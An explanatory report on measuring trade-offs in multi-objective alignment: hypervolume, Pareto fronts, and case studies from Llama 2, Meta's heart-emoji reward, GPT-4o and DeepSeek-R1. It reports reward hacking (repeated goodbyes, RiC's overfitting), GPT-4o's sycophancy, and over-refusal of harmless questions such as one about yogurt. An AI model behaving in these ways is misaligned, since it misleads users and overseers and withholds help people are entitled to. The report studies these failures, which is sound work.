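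A method's hypervolume is the size of the region of scores that lie above a chosen reference point and that at least one of the method's policies matches or beats. With two attributes, this size is an area. From the reference point (0, 0), Y's region is a rectangle with area 2.5 × 2.3 = 5.75. X's region is a staircase with steps of height 3, 2 and 1, each one unit wide, so its area is 6.

| Reference point | Method X | Method Y |
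|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 6 | 5.75 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1.95 |

Moving the reference point to (1, 1) reverses the ranking, although the policies are the same. X's two extreme policies now add nothing, because each equals rather than exceeds the reference point on one attribute.

Researchers often calculate the reference point from their results. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (Lee, Cho and Park, 2026) takes the lowest score that any method received on each attribute and subtracts 10 percent of the range. For X and Y, this gives (0.8, 0.8), and Y leads by 2.55 to 1.84. Adding a third method that scored only (0, 0) would move the reference point to (−0.3, −0.3), and X would lead by 7.89 to 7.28. It is therefore worth checking whether a ranking holds for several reference points.

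The number of policies also affects the comparison, because adding a policy can never reduce a method's hypervolume. If the researchers had trained only X's two extreme policies, X's hypervolume would have been 5 with the reference point at (0, 0), which is lower than Y's.

### Tracing a front

To draw a front, researchers need policies that make different trade-offs. The most direct way to get them is to train a separate policy for each set of reward weights, such as 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.1 for safety, or 0.8 and 0.2. Lee and colleagues did this for 11 sets of weights with a 7-billion-parameter model, which took 102 GPU-hours.

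Rewarded soups, a method that Ramé and colleagues introduced in 2023, needs only one training run per attribute. If θ_H stands for the parameters of a policy trained on helpfulness alone, and θ_S for those of a policy trained on safety alone, a user who wants weights of w and 1 − w gets a policy with the parameters

wθ_H + (1 − w)θ_S.

Averaging parameters takes very little computing, so researchers can create as many points as they like. The two policies must start from the same model. Even then, training never optimizes the averaged policies, so they may make poor trade-offs. A later variant, bone soups, trains the policies on mixed rewards, such as 70 percent helpfulness and 30 percent safety, before averaging them. Lee and colleagues tried several mixtures, and the front collapsed for some, including one the method's developers had recommended.

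A third approach is to train one policy to follow whatever weights it receives. Lee and colleagues write the weights into the prompt, as in "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful." Their method, MAESTRO, trains more often on the weights for which the current policy does worst. One run took 9 GPU-hours. On BeaverTails, a dataset of mostly harmful questions, MAESTRO's hypervolume for harmlessness and helpfulness was 10.59, compared with 9.48 for bone soups and 8.79 for rewarded soups.

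Most of these methods rely on weighted sums, which can't reach every point on a front. Suppose only three policies are possible, with scores of (10, 2), (5, 5) and (2, 10). None dominates another. If the first attribute has weight w and the second has 1 − w, the policies' weighted sums are 2 + 8w, 5 and 10 − 8w. At least one of the extreme policies has a sum of 6 or more, so no choice of weights selects the balanced policy.

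On a graph, all points with the same weighted sum lie on a straight line. Maximizing the sum pushes that line outward until it touches the last point. Where the front curves inward between two points (a concave stretch), the line passes the points in the middle and last touches the stretch at one of its ends. If the balanced policy scored (7, 7) instead, the front would bulge outward, and any w between 0.375 and 0.625 would select that policy.

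In *ParetoHqD*, Gu, Wang and colleagues (2025) avoid weighted sums for this reason. For each trade-off, they draw a line through the space of scores and fine-tune a policy on the 100 high-scoring examples closest to it. To test the method, they built a dataset whose front had a concave stretch. Selecting examples by weighted sum left that stretch empty.

That result concerns individual training examples, and concave stretches may matter less for a policy's average scores. If a developer sent half of all prompts to the (10, 2) policy and half to the (2, 10) policy, the average would be (6, 6), which dominates (5, 5). Lee and colleagues note that if policies can be mixed freely, weighted sums no longer miss part of the front, though they call this an idealization for any single model. The mixture also isn't a substitute for a balanced policy, because every user still gets an extreme response.

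### PARM's hypervolume gain

*PARM* (Lin, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) compares methods, most of which steer a language model without retraining it. A small reward model rates each possible next word or part of a word, and the ratings are used to adjust the main model's probabilities. The earlier method GenARM uses a separate reward model for each attribute and combines their ratings according to the weight the user gives each attribute, while PARM uses one reward model that takes those weights as an input.

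In the first task, Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter model, answered 1,500 prompts written to draw out harmful responses. The researchers tried 11 sets of weights for helpfulness and harmlessness. They also tested rewarded soups and MOD, which combines the next-word predictions of two fine-tuned policies.

| Method | Hypervolume | Mean inner product |
|---|---|---|
| Rewarded soups | 69.79 | 1.40 |
| MOD | 89.96 | 2.15 |
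| GenARM | 99.34 | 0.80 |
| PARM | 113.38 | 2.59 |

PARM's hypervolume was 14.1 percent larger than GenARM's. When the same small reward models steered a 65-billion-parameter version of Alpaca, the difference was 6.1 percent.

The mean inner product is the average score under the weights the user requested, while hypervolume doesn't depend on those weights. If a method gave its most harmless responses to users who asked for helpfulness, and its most helpful responses to users who asked for harmlessness, its mean inner product would fall but its hypervolume would stay the same. GenARM came second on hypervolume but last on mean inner product, so it seems to have reached good trade-offs without reliably giving users the ones they requested.

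For this task, PARM and GenARM learned from the dataset's own labels for helpfulness and harmlessness, and two public reward models that did not supply the training signal scored the test responses. This separation makes the gain more credible, although the scoring models came from the group that built the dataset and could share biases with its labels.

The second task added humor. PARM's hypervolume was 82.12 and GenARM's was 44.38, a gain of 85 percent. Three public reward models scored the responses, but Lin and colleagues don't say clearly where the training labels came from. The conversations came from the HH-RLHF dataset, which has no humor labels, so the scoring models probably also labeled the training data. In that case, the larger gain is weaker evidence, because PARM learned to raise the same scores used to test it.

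The paper gives no reference point for either task, so the percentages are hard to interpret. In the example with methods X and Y, Y is either 4 percent behind X or 95 percent ahead, depending on the reference point.

### When both axes are wrong

A policy's front moves outward when it learns to exploit the scorers on both axes, even if its responses haven't improved. Lee and colleagues checked for this by rescoring each method's existing responses with reward models not used in training. MAESTRO still had the outermost front for harmlessness and helpfulness. The front for Rewards-in-Context (RiC), which fine-tunes a model on prompts that state target scores, fell far behind those of the methods trained with reinforcement learning. The researchers conclude that RiC had overfitted to the reward models used in training. Before the rescoring, RiC already had the lowest hypervolume of the five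 methods on BeaverTails.

The new scores also revealed a flaw in every method. On HH-RLHF, policies set to prioritize harmlessness refused harmless questions, including one about the health benefits of yogurt. The harmlessness model used in training rewarded these refusals, but the held-out one penalized them. As a result, the half of each front that favored harmlessness got worse on both axes, where it had previously appeared to trade helpfulness for harmlessness. Lee and colleagues took that harmlessness model from RiC's developers. Lin and colleagues followed the same developers in choosing scorers for their second task, so PARM's result there may have the same problem.

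Broken text can also receive high reward scores. Gu and colleagues counted a response as collapsed if it repeated any short phrase more than three times or contained fewer than five words. The table shows their results for an assistant task scored on two attributes. The MODPO method trains directly on preference pairs.

| Method | Collapsed responses | Hypervolume |
|---|---|---|
| Separate training runs | 35.4% | 0.38 |
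| Rewarded soups | 31.3% | 0.36 |
| MOD | 49.7% | 0.35 |
| MODPO | 14.0% | 0.51 |
| RiC | 41.9% | 0.63 |
| ParetoHqD | 7.0% | 0.75 |

RiC had the second-highest hypervolume even though more than 40 percent of its responses had collapsed by this definition. The rule is crude, because a good long answer can repeat a phrase such as "you can" four times. But the rate was only 18.6 percent for the model before fine-tuning, so length alone probably doesn't explain such high rates.

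Gu and colleagues' control experiment suggests that the amount of training data caused the collapse, rather than the linear weighting they blame. Fine-tuning on the whole dataset led to a collapse rate of 35.7 percent. Fine-tuning on 100 examples per trade-off lowered it to 6.7 percent when a weighted sum selected the examples, and to 6.1 percent when their own method did.

The hypervolume comparison is biased toward ParetoHqD because the same reward models selected its training examples and scored its responses, and because separate training runs and MODPO had only five policies each, while the other methods had 11. Those two had fewer policies because of the compute they require.

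### Different distances from the starting model

A method can also appear better because its policies have trained further. In the earlier example with four responses, the policy at β = 1 is as safe as the policy at β = 0.5 and more complete, so it dominates, even though both come from the same method. They differ in their KL divergence from the starting policy, which is 0.44 at β = 1 and only 0.14 at β = 0.5. The policy at β = 1 is also less accurate, but a plot of safety against completeness doesn't show this.

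Using the same KL penalty for every method doesn't guarantee that the trained policies end up the same distance from the starting model. Lee and colleagues point out that when a policy is trained on two attributes, with an average weight of one half on each, each attribute may influence it only half as strongly as it would influence a policy trained on that attribute alone. The same penalty can therefore keep the two-attribute policy closer to the starting model. Reducing the penalty for MAESTRO improved its fronts, but those runs also had a higher KL target, which may explain part of the improvement.

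*Inference-Aware Meta-Alignment of LLMs via Non-Linear GRPO* (Takakura, Wachi and colleagues, 2026) instead sets the same target distance for every policy, a KL divergence of 0.1, and lets the training program adjust the penalty to reach it. The paper compares ordinary GRPO with a method that prepares a policy for best-of-four sampling, in which the policy writes four responses and the user gets the one that scores highest on the attribute they care about.

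A simplified version of an example in their paper shows why the two methods might produce different policies. Suppose a response is a number y between 0 and 1. One attribute has the score 1 − y², which is highest at 0, and the other has 1 − (1 − y)², which is highest at 1. A policy that always answers 0.5 scores 0.75 on both. A policy that answers 0 half the time and 1 the other half averages only 0.5 on both, so the first policy dominates it. If we instead sample four responses and keep the best one on whichever attribute the user chooses, the first policy still scores 0.75. The second averages 0.94, because it scores 0 only when all four responses are at the wrong end, which happens one time in 16.

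Takakura and colleagues got a similar result when they trained Alpaca on helpfulness and harmlessness with various weights. When users got a single response, their method did no better than ordinary GRPO. With best-of-four sampling, its Pareto front was farther out than GRPO's. Since the training targets were the same, a larger KL budget is unlikely to explain the difference.

A front therefore depends on both the policy and the sampling method, so a developer who plans to deploy single responses would learn little from a best-of-four front. The researchers trained with 4-billion-parameter reward models and scored the policies with larger ones based on 32-billion-parameter models. Scoring with the larger models is a useful check, but all the reward models come from the Qwen family and may share errors.

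### Noise and extra attributes

Researchers often publish fronts without a measure of uncertainty. Lin and colleagues give one hypervolume per method, as do Gu and colleagues. Lee and colleagues report averages and standard deviations over five random seeds, so readers can tell large gains from small ones. On BeaverTails, MAESTRO led bone soups 10.59 to 9.48, with standard deviations of 0.22 and 0.11. On a summarization task, it led 1.478 to 1.470, with standard deviations of 0.111 and 0.026. Lee and colleagues count both as first places for MAESTRO, but the second lead is much too small relative to the standard deviations to be meaningful.

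*Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models* (He and Maghsudi, 2025) plots component curves for the sentiment and length rewards, with their standard deviation over eight trials.

Noise also makes fronts look better than they are, because the policies on the edge are partly there by luck, as the highest-scoring checkpoint in a run often is. If 11 policies are equally good and their two scores have independent noise, the measured front will contain only about three of them on average. Developers can estimate how much a front depends on the choice of test prompts:

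1. Draw a new set of prompts at random from the original set, allowing repeats, until it is the same size.
2. Recalculate every checkpoint's average scores and find the front again.
3. Repeat this 1,000 times and count how often each checkpoint is on the front.

A checkpoint that appears on 95 percent of these fronts is a much safer choice than one that appears on 40 percent. This procedure doesn't measure how much another training run would differ, which only repeating the training can show.

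Fronts also become less useful as developers add attributes. Suppose 20 checkpoints have independent random scores on two attributes. If they are ranked by the first attribute, the checkpoint in position k is undominated only if it has the best second score among the top k, which has a probability of 1/k. The expected number on the front is therefore

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/20 ≈ 3.6.

| Number of attributes | Average number undominated out of 20 |
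|---|---|
| 2 | 3.6 |
| 3 | 7.3 |
| 4 | 11.0 |
| 5 | 14.2 |

Real scores aren't independent. If two scores nearly duplicate each other, as helpfulness and correctness often do, the front stays short because the second score adds few options to it. If the attributes conflict, the front is longer than the table shows. In Lee and colleagues' tests, the reward models for harmlessness and helpfulness ranked a pair of responses in the same order only about 26 percent of the time.

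Apart from exact ties, adding an attribute never removes an option from the Pareto front. If developers included the number of commas as an attribute to minimize, the worst checkpoint in the run could stay on the front by having the fewest commas. They should therefore leave out any attribute if they wouldn't accept a loss on another attribute to improve it.

### Choosing a checkpoint

Both the training scorer and a held-out evaluator graded the four checkpoints from the invented training run at the beginning of this report. The scores below are for helpfulness, safety and concision, in that order.

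| Training step | Training scores | On the front? | Held-out scores | On the front? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50, 0.90, 0.40 | Yes | 0.50, 0.90, 0.40 | No, step 100 dominates it |
| 100 | 0.62, 0.88, 0.55 | Yes | 0.53, 0.90, 0.41 | Yes |
| 200 | 0.72, 0.82, 0.66 | Yes | 0.50, 0.91, 0.38 | Yes |
| 300 | 0.80, 0.74, 0.72 | Yes | 0.46, 0.91, 0.35 | No, step 200 dominates it |

On the training scores, every checkpoint is on the Pareto front, because each is more helpful and less safe than the one before. On the held-out scores, the first and last checkpoints drop off the front, including the one with the highest training reward. Steps 100 and 200 both remain on it, and the differences of 0.01 to 0.03 between them could easily be noise.

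Suppose instead that the training scores are accurate. A developer can then compare the gain in helpfulness with the loss in safety over each interval. From step 0 to step 100, helpfulness rises by 0.12 and safety falls by 0.02, a ratio of six to one. The ratio drops to about 1.7 to one from step 100 to step 200, and to one to one over the last 100 steps. These ratios make the trade-off easier to see, but someone still has to decide how much safety to give up for a given gain in helpfulness.

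Some training algorithms determine the trade-off automatically. He and Maghsudi's method recalculates the weights throughout training. They prove that, under certain assumptions, it reaches a point where no small change to the policy would improve every score at once. Many trade-offs can meet that condition, so developers still need to check whether the one they got is acceptable.

Another approach is to set a minimum for one attribute and pick the checkpoint with the highest total reward among those that meet it. With the weights from the original run, step 300 has the highest total reward, 0.77. Requiring a safety score of at least 0.80 removes that checkpoint and leaves step 200 with the highest total, 0.74. Raising the minimum to 0.85 changes the choice to step 100, at 0.68. Unlike the component thresholds that Moskovitz and colleagues built into training, this minimum applies only after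 training.

Setting a minimum score on one attribute and maximizing the other can also select a policy that no weighted sum would. Suppose three policies score (10, 2), (5, 5) and (2, 10) on two attributes. Requiring at least 4 on the second attribute rules out the first policy, and the policy at (5, 5) then has the highest remaining score on the first attribute.

A measured score just above the minimum may be there by chance. Suppose a developer requires 85 percent of responses to be safe, and 86 percent of responses to 300 test prompts are. The standard error is √(0.86 × 0.14 / 300), or about 2 percentage points, so the true rate could easily be 83 percent. The developer should test more prompts or require a wider margin.

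The average safety score also depends on the mix of test prompts. If 90 percent of the prompts are harmless, a policy can average 95 percent for safety while giving unsafe responses to half of the dangerous ones. Developers therefore need to apply the safety minimum to the dangerous prompts separately.

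## Reports from developers of deployed models

Companies that release models also have to choose among checkpoints, and several have described how they combined separate rewards and what went wrong. Their accounts cover larger models than most of the experiments so far, and the results affected real users. But the companies decide what to disclose, rarely train a second model for comparison, and seldom publish complete curves for each reward component.

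### Llama 2's two reward models

*LLAMA 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes how Meta trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety. The researchers expected a single model to struggle with both, because a helpful answer to a dangerous question is unsafe. Annotators compared pairs of responses under separate guidelines for each quality. The table shows how often each reward model agreed with the annotators on comparisons not used in training.

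| Reward model | Safety comparisons | Helpfulness comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | 64.5% | 56.2% |
| Helpfulness | 62.8% | 63.2% |

On safety comparisons, the safety model was only 1.7 points ahead of the helpfulness model, probably in part because the helpfulness model had also learned from some of the safety data. A rise in both models' scores was therefore weaker evidence of two separate improvements than one might expect from their names.

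For reinforcement learning, the team used a rule instead of a weighted sum:

- If the prompt carried a tag marking it as risky, or if the safety score was below 0.15, the reward was the safety score.
- Otherwise, the reward was the helpfulness score.

They then rescaled the result to keep training stable. Only one score counts for any response, so the other can change without affecting the reward. Suppose two responses to an untagged prompt have safety scores of 0.90 and 0.20, and helpfulness scores of 0.60 and 0.80. The second response gets the higher reward, although its safety score is much lower. If its safety score were 0.14, its reward would drop from 0.80 to 0.14. To interpret a falling safety curve under this rule, an engineer would need to know how many responses were rewarded by their safety score.

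The threshold also missed many unsafe responses. On Meta's safety test set, 89 percent of the responses scoring below 0.15 were unsafe, but 45 percent of all unsafe responses scored above it. The tags partly made up for this, because the safety score always applied to responses to tagged prompts.

Meta trained five successive versions of Llama 2, RLHF-V1 to RLHF-V5, and collected new comparisons to keep the reward models accurate on the latest policy's responses. At each round, the team first checked whether the reward scores had improved, then had people evaluate the major versions. They plotted helpfulness and safety as win rates against ChatGPT. By the reward models' scores, Llama 2 passed 50 percent on both after the third version.

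Touvron and colleagues knew that these scores might favor their own model, so they added several checks. Three annotators rated responses on a seven-point scale, and the reward scores broadly matched their ratings. The scores also showed no sign of diverging from those of a more general reward model trained on public data. With GPT-4 as an outside judge, the latest version had a smaller lead over ChatGPT, but its win rate was still above 60 percent. In a separate test on about 4,000 helpfulness prompts, people preferred the largest Llama 2 model 36 percent of the time and called 31.5 percent of comparisons ties, which leaves 32.5 percent for ChatGPT. The lead appeared smallest when people judged, although the prompts differed between tests.

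The developers noticed two other problems by reading responses. One was that the third version had become worse at writing rhymes. They had trained it only on responses from the second version, and they report that adding the best responses from all earlier versions fixed the problem, though they give no figures.

The other problem came up when the team trained six variants on the same helpfulness data but different amounts of safety data, from none to all of about 100,000 examples. With more safety data, average safety improved and average helpfulness stayed flat, but people who talked to the models found that they answered some harmless questions too cautiously. The team then built a classifier to count false refusals, which increased with the amount of safety data. Even with all the safety data, only about 0.05 percent of responses to the ordinary helpfulness prompts were false refusals.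 If each one lowered the helpfulness score by a full point, the average would fall by just 0.0005. The false refusal rate was much higher on 210 harmless prompts written to sound dangerous, such as a request for a candy recipe called "Christmas Crack."

### A reward for users' reactions

Meta later added a reward based on users' reactions to its chatbot. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a model to predict whether a response would receive a heart emoji, which users gave to about one message in a thousand. They chose hearts partly because users who gave them more often were more likely to still be using the chatbot a week or two later. Thumbs-up ratings had a weaker link with continued use.

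Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the reward model's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts when users tried them. Its scores had little correlation with length. But it was poor at telling factual responses from false ones, and it sometimes penalized appropriate refusals. The researchers hadn't directly optimized any of the ten versions for hearts, so the correlation couldn't show how well the score would predict hearts once a policy was trained to maximize it.

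They then trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 policy three times. In each run, helpfulness had a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3, while the weight on predicted hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. The run with a weight of 0 gave them a proper baseline, which developers' reports often lack. For the live test, they randomly assigned users to one of the three models and collected at least a million prompts for each.

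| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on predicted hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Predicted-heart score | 0.0221 | 0.0260 | 0.0293 |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| False refusals | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Hearts in the live test, relative to baseline | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

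The aggressive model's gain is clear, but the moderate model's is less certain, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 0.7 to 19 percent if every prompt is treated as independent. The true interval is probably wider, because some users give hearts much more readily than others and may have sent many prompts.

The responses became more cheerful, and the aggressive model sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to a user who hadn't ended the conversation. In the training data, messages containing "bye" had been twice as likely as average to receive a heart, since people often leave a heart at the end of a chat. Han and colleagues found the habit by reading responses, then counted how often "bye" appeared.

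None of the logged scores identified this behavior. The predicted-heart score rose, as training intended. The helpfulness score fell by 0.25 points, which indicated that something had gotten worse but not what. The researchers attributed the fall to spending part of the training on another goal. Safety violations rose by about the same amount in both models, so that measure didn't distinguish the model with obvious repeated goodbyes from the other one.

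The researchers describe the loss of helpfulness as 4 percent for the moderate model and 16 percent for the aggressive one. Those percentages mean little for a model trained on comparisons, since adding 10 to every score would reduce the 16 percent loss to about 2 percent without changing any comparison. Win rates are easier to interpret. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a response that scores 0.25 points lower than another wins 44 percent of comparisons with it.

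The live test couldn't reveal the problem either, because users did give the aggressive model more hearts. Its predicted score rose by 33 percent and its actual hearts by 28 percent, so the reward model had predicted reactions fairly well. The main mistake was treating a heart as a sign of a good answer.

Han and colleagues report visible reward hacking only in the aggressive model, but a lower threshold could include the moderate one. The moderate model said "bye" almost three times as often as the baseline, a clear early sign of the same habit, though it didn't repeat itself. Both models asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. A count of goodbyes or follow-up questions would have made a useful component curve.

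The shortcut may have been easier to learn because each reward model scored responses to its own set of prompts. The helpfulness model apparently didn't grade the responses that earned reward for predicted hearts. The researchers suggest, but didn't test, rewarding hearts only when the helpfulness score is high, so that both models would score the same response.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

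OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a widely used ChatGPT model, on April 24 and 25, 2025. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By April 27, the company had decided the behavior was unacceptable. It changed the model's system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version the next day.

OpenAI's short first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the model's sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. Its longer account of May 2, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), said the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believed, in what it called an early assessment, that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had limited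 sycophancy.

Before launch, OpenAI's offline evaluations, which score a model on fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said its behavior felt slightly off, though several were more concerned about its tone and style. Nobody had told the testers to look for sycophancy, and although OpenAI had discussed that risk before, its deployment tests didn't measure it. OpenAI launched the model despite the testers' concerns because users in the trial had responded well. It later called this the wrong decision.

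OpenAI promised several changes to the process:

- Problems with behavior, including hallucination, deception and personality, can block a launch even if the metrics look good.
- Tests for sycophancy become part of the review before deployment.
- Some updates go first to users who volunteer to try them and give feedback.
- Spot checks and hands-on testing carry more weight in the final decision.

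The sycophancy tests address the known fault most directly, but only giving more weight to testers' impressions would help with a fault that nobody has identified yet.

Neither account gives the weight of the feedback signal, the scores on any reward component, or any training curves. OpenAI states that the primary signal lost influence but doesn't say how it measured this or whether the primary score fell. Any claim about what the component curves looked like is therefore an inference.

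A hypothetical example shows how individually harmless changes could combine in the way OpenAI describes. Suppose an agreeable answer scores 0.20 lower than an honest one on the primary reward and 0.50 higher on predicted user feedback, which has a weight of 0.3. The agreeable answer's total is 0.05 lower, so training still favors honesty. Then suppose memory lets the model tailor its praise, which raises the feedback advantage to 0.70. The agreeable answer's total is now 0.01 higher. With memory but no feedback reward, it would still be 0.20 lower.

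In this example, the primary score would fall as agreeable answers became more common, and a developer who plotted it separately could see the decline. With GPT-4o, the primary score might not have fallen, because other improvements in the same update could have raised it enough to hide the damage.

*GPT 4o sycophancy post mortem*, a commentary on the episode, quotes Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher, who took the account to mean that OpenAI had used thumbs ratings as an extra reward for the first time. Lowe also said that including thumbs-up data at all is risky. The results of Han and colleagues support the concern about rewarding users' approval, but they involved a different reaction and model. No one has published a comparison of GPT-4o trained with and without the feedback signal, so how much the signal contributed to the sycophancy remains unknown.

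### Tracing a habit to one reward

A year later, OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) described a less serious problem that separate reward signals did help diagnose. The company's models had begun to mention goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1, the word "goblin" appeared in ChatGPT's responses 175 percent more often. Users had complained that the model was overfamiliar, and a safety researcher asked colleagues to include the creatures in a check of its verbal habits.

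The cause of the goblin mentions became clearer with GPT-5.4. Users could choose a "Nerdy" personality, which accounted for 2.5 percent of ChatGPT responses but 66.7 percent of goblin mentions. Mentions were therefore about 78 times as frequent with that personality as without it. OpenAI then compared training responses that mentioned goblins or gremlins with others written for the same task. The reward for the Nerdy personality scored the responses with those words higher in 76.2 percent of the datasets.

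This comparison applies the covariance rule to a single component, and it can reveal a preference that the component's curve would not show. The personality score could rise because the model was actually becoming more playful, and goblins were one way to be playful.

The habit also spread to prompts without the Nerdy instructions, where the reward did not apply. During training, mentions of the creatures increased by nearly the same proportion on these prompts as on Nerdy ones. OpenAI suggests that later training made this worse because it reused responses that already mentioned the creatures. An engineer who checked the personality reward only on Nerdy prompts would have missed the spread.

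The evidence for the cause is good but incomplete. OpenAI reports in how many datasets the reward favored the words, but not by how much, and it gives no equivalent figure for the other rewards. It also removed the reward and filtered the training data together, so their effects can't be separated.

People noticed the problem first in both of OpenAI's cases, as they did with Llama 2's false refusals. This could reflect what companies choose to publish. A team that sees a component score fall, corrects the reward and releases a good model has little reason to write about it. OpenAI was explaining faults that its users had already encountered. These accounts therefore can't show how often component scores give a useful early warning.

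### Scores from open training reports

Developers who release their models' weights often disclose more about training. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a reasoning model trained with rewards for correct answers, formatting, helpfulness, safety and use of a consistent language. DeepSeek found that the helpfulness reward kept rising while the policy got worse at Codeforces programming contests. DeepSeek therefore used the learned preference rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage of reinforcement learning.

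The two curves alone don't prove DeepSeek's claim that this was reward hacking. The policy may have become more helpful in conversation while losing some programming skill, in which case the helpfulness score was not at fault. Distinguishing the two explanations would require checking whether the conversational responses had really improved. DeepSeek's decision to limit the training was reasonable in either case.

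In the same report, DeepSeek tested the language reward, which is the share of words in the model's reasoning that belong to the intended language, by training a 7-billion-parameter model with and without it. The model increasingly mixed languages without the reward, whereas its language consistency stayed stable with it. Mathematics scores were similar in both runs, and programming scores were slightly lower with the reward. This comparison is stronger evidence than the helpfulness curve because the runs differ in a known reward, though the model was much smaller than DeepSeek-R1.

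*Olmo 3* (2025) gives scores for separate skills at the end of three training stages. The first is supervised fine-tuning on example answers. The model then learns directly from preference pairs, without a reward model, and finally goes through reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming, instruction following and chat. These are some of the results for the 7-billion-parameter reasoning model:

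| Test | After fine-tuning | After preference training | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following (IFEval) | 77.9 | 75.9 | 88.2 |
| Chat (AlpacaEval, corrected for length) | 43.9 | 50.6 | 52.1 |
| Safety | 65.8 | 67.7 | 70.7 |
| Mathematics (AIME 2024) | 69.6 | 74.6 | 71.6 |
| Mathematics (AIME 2025) | 57.6 | 62.7 | 64.6 |
| Science questions (GPQA) | 45.8 | 48.6 | 46.2 |

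Preference training improved chat but slightly reduced instruction following, which then rose by 12.3 points when reinforcement learning rewarded it. Safety also improved in the last stage, although the training prompts came from four other areas. In the full results, performance improved on 13 of the 17 tests during that stage and declined on four.

Some of the declines may be noise. The AIME 2024 score fell by 3.0 points while the AIME 2025 score rose by 1.9. Each test has only 30 problems, so one problem is worth 3.3 points. Each score is an average over three runs, which reduces sampling noise but not the effect of having so few problems.

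The developers didn't use these tests as rewards, but they did use them to choose checkpoints in the first two stages, which probably inflated those scores a little. Three checkpoints also can't show when a skill began to decline within a stage. Because the developers released their reinforcement learning prompts, other researchers can run some of the missing comparisons, such as repeating the run without chat rewards.
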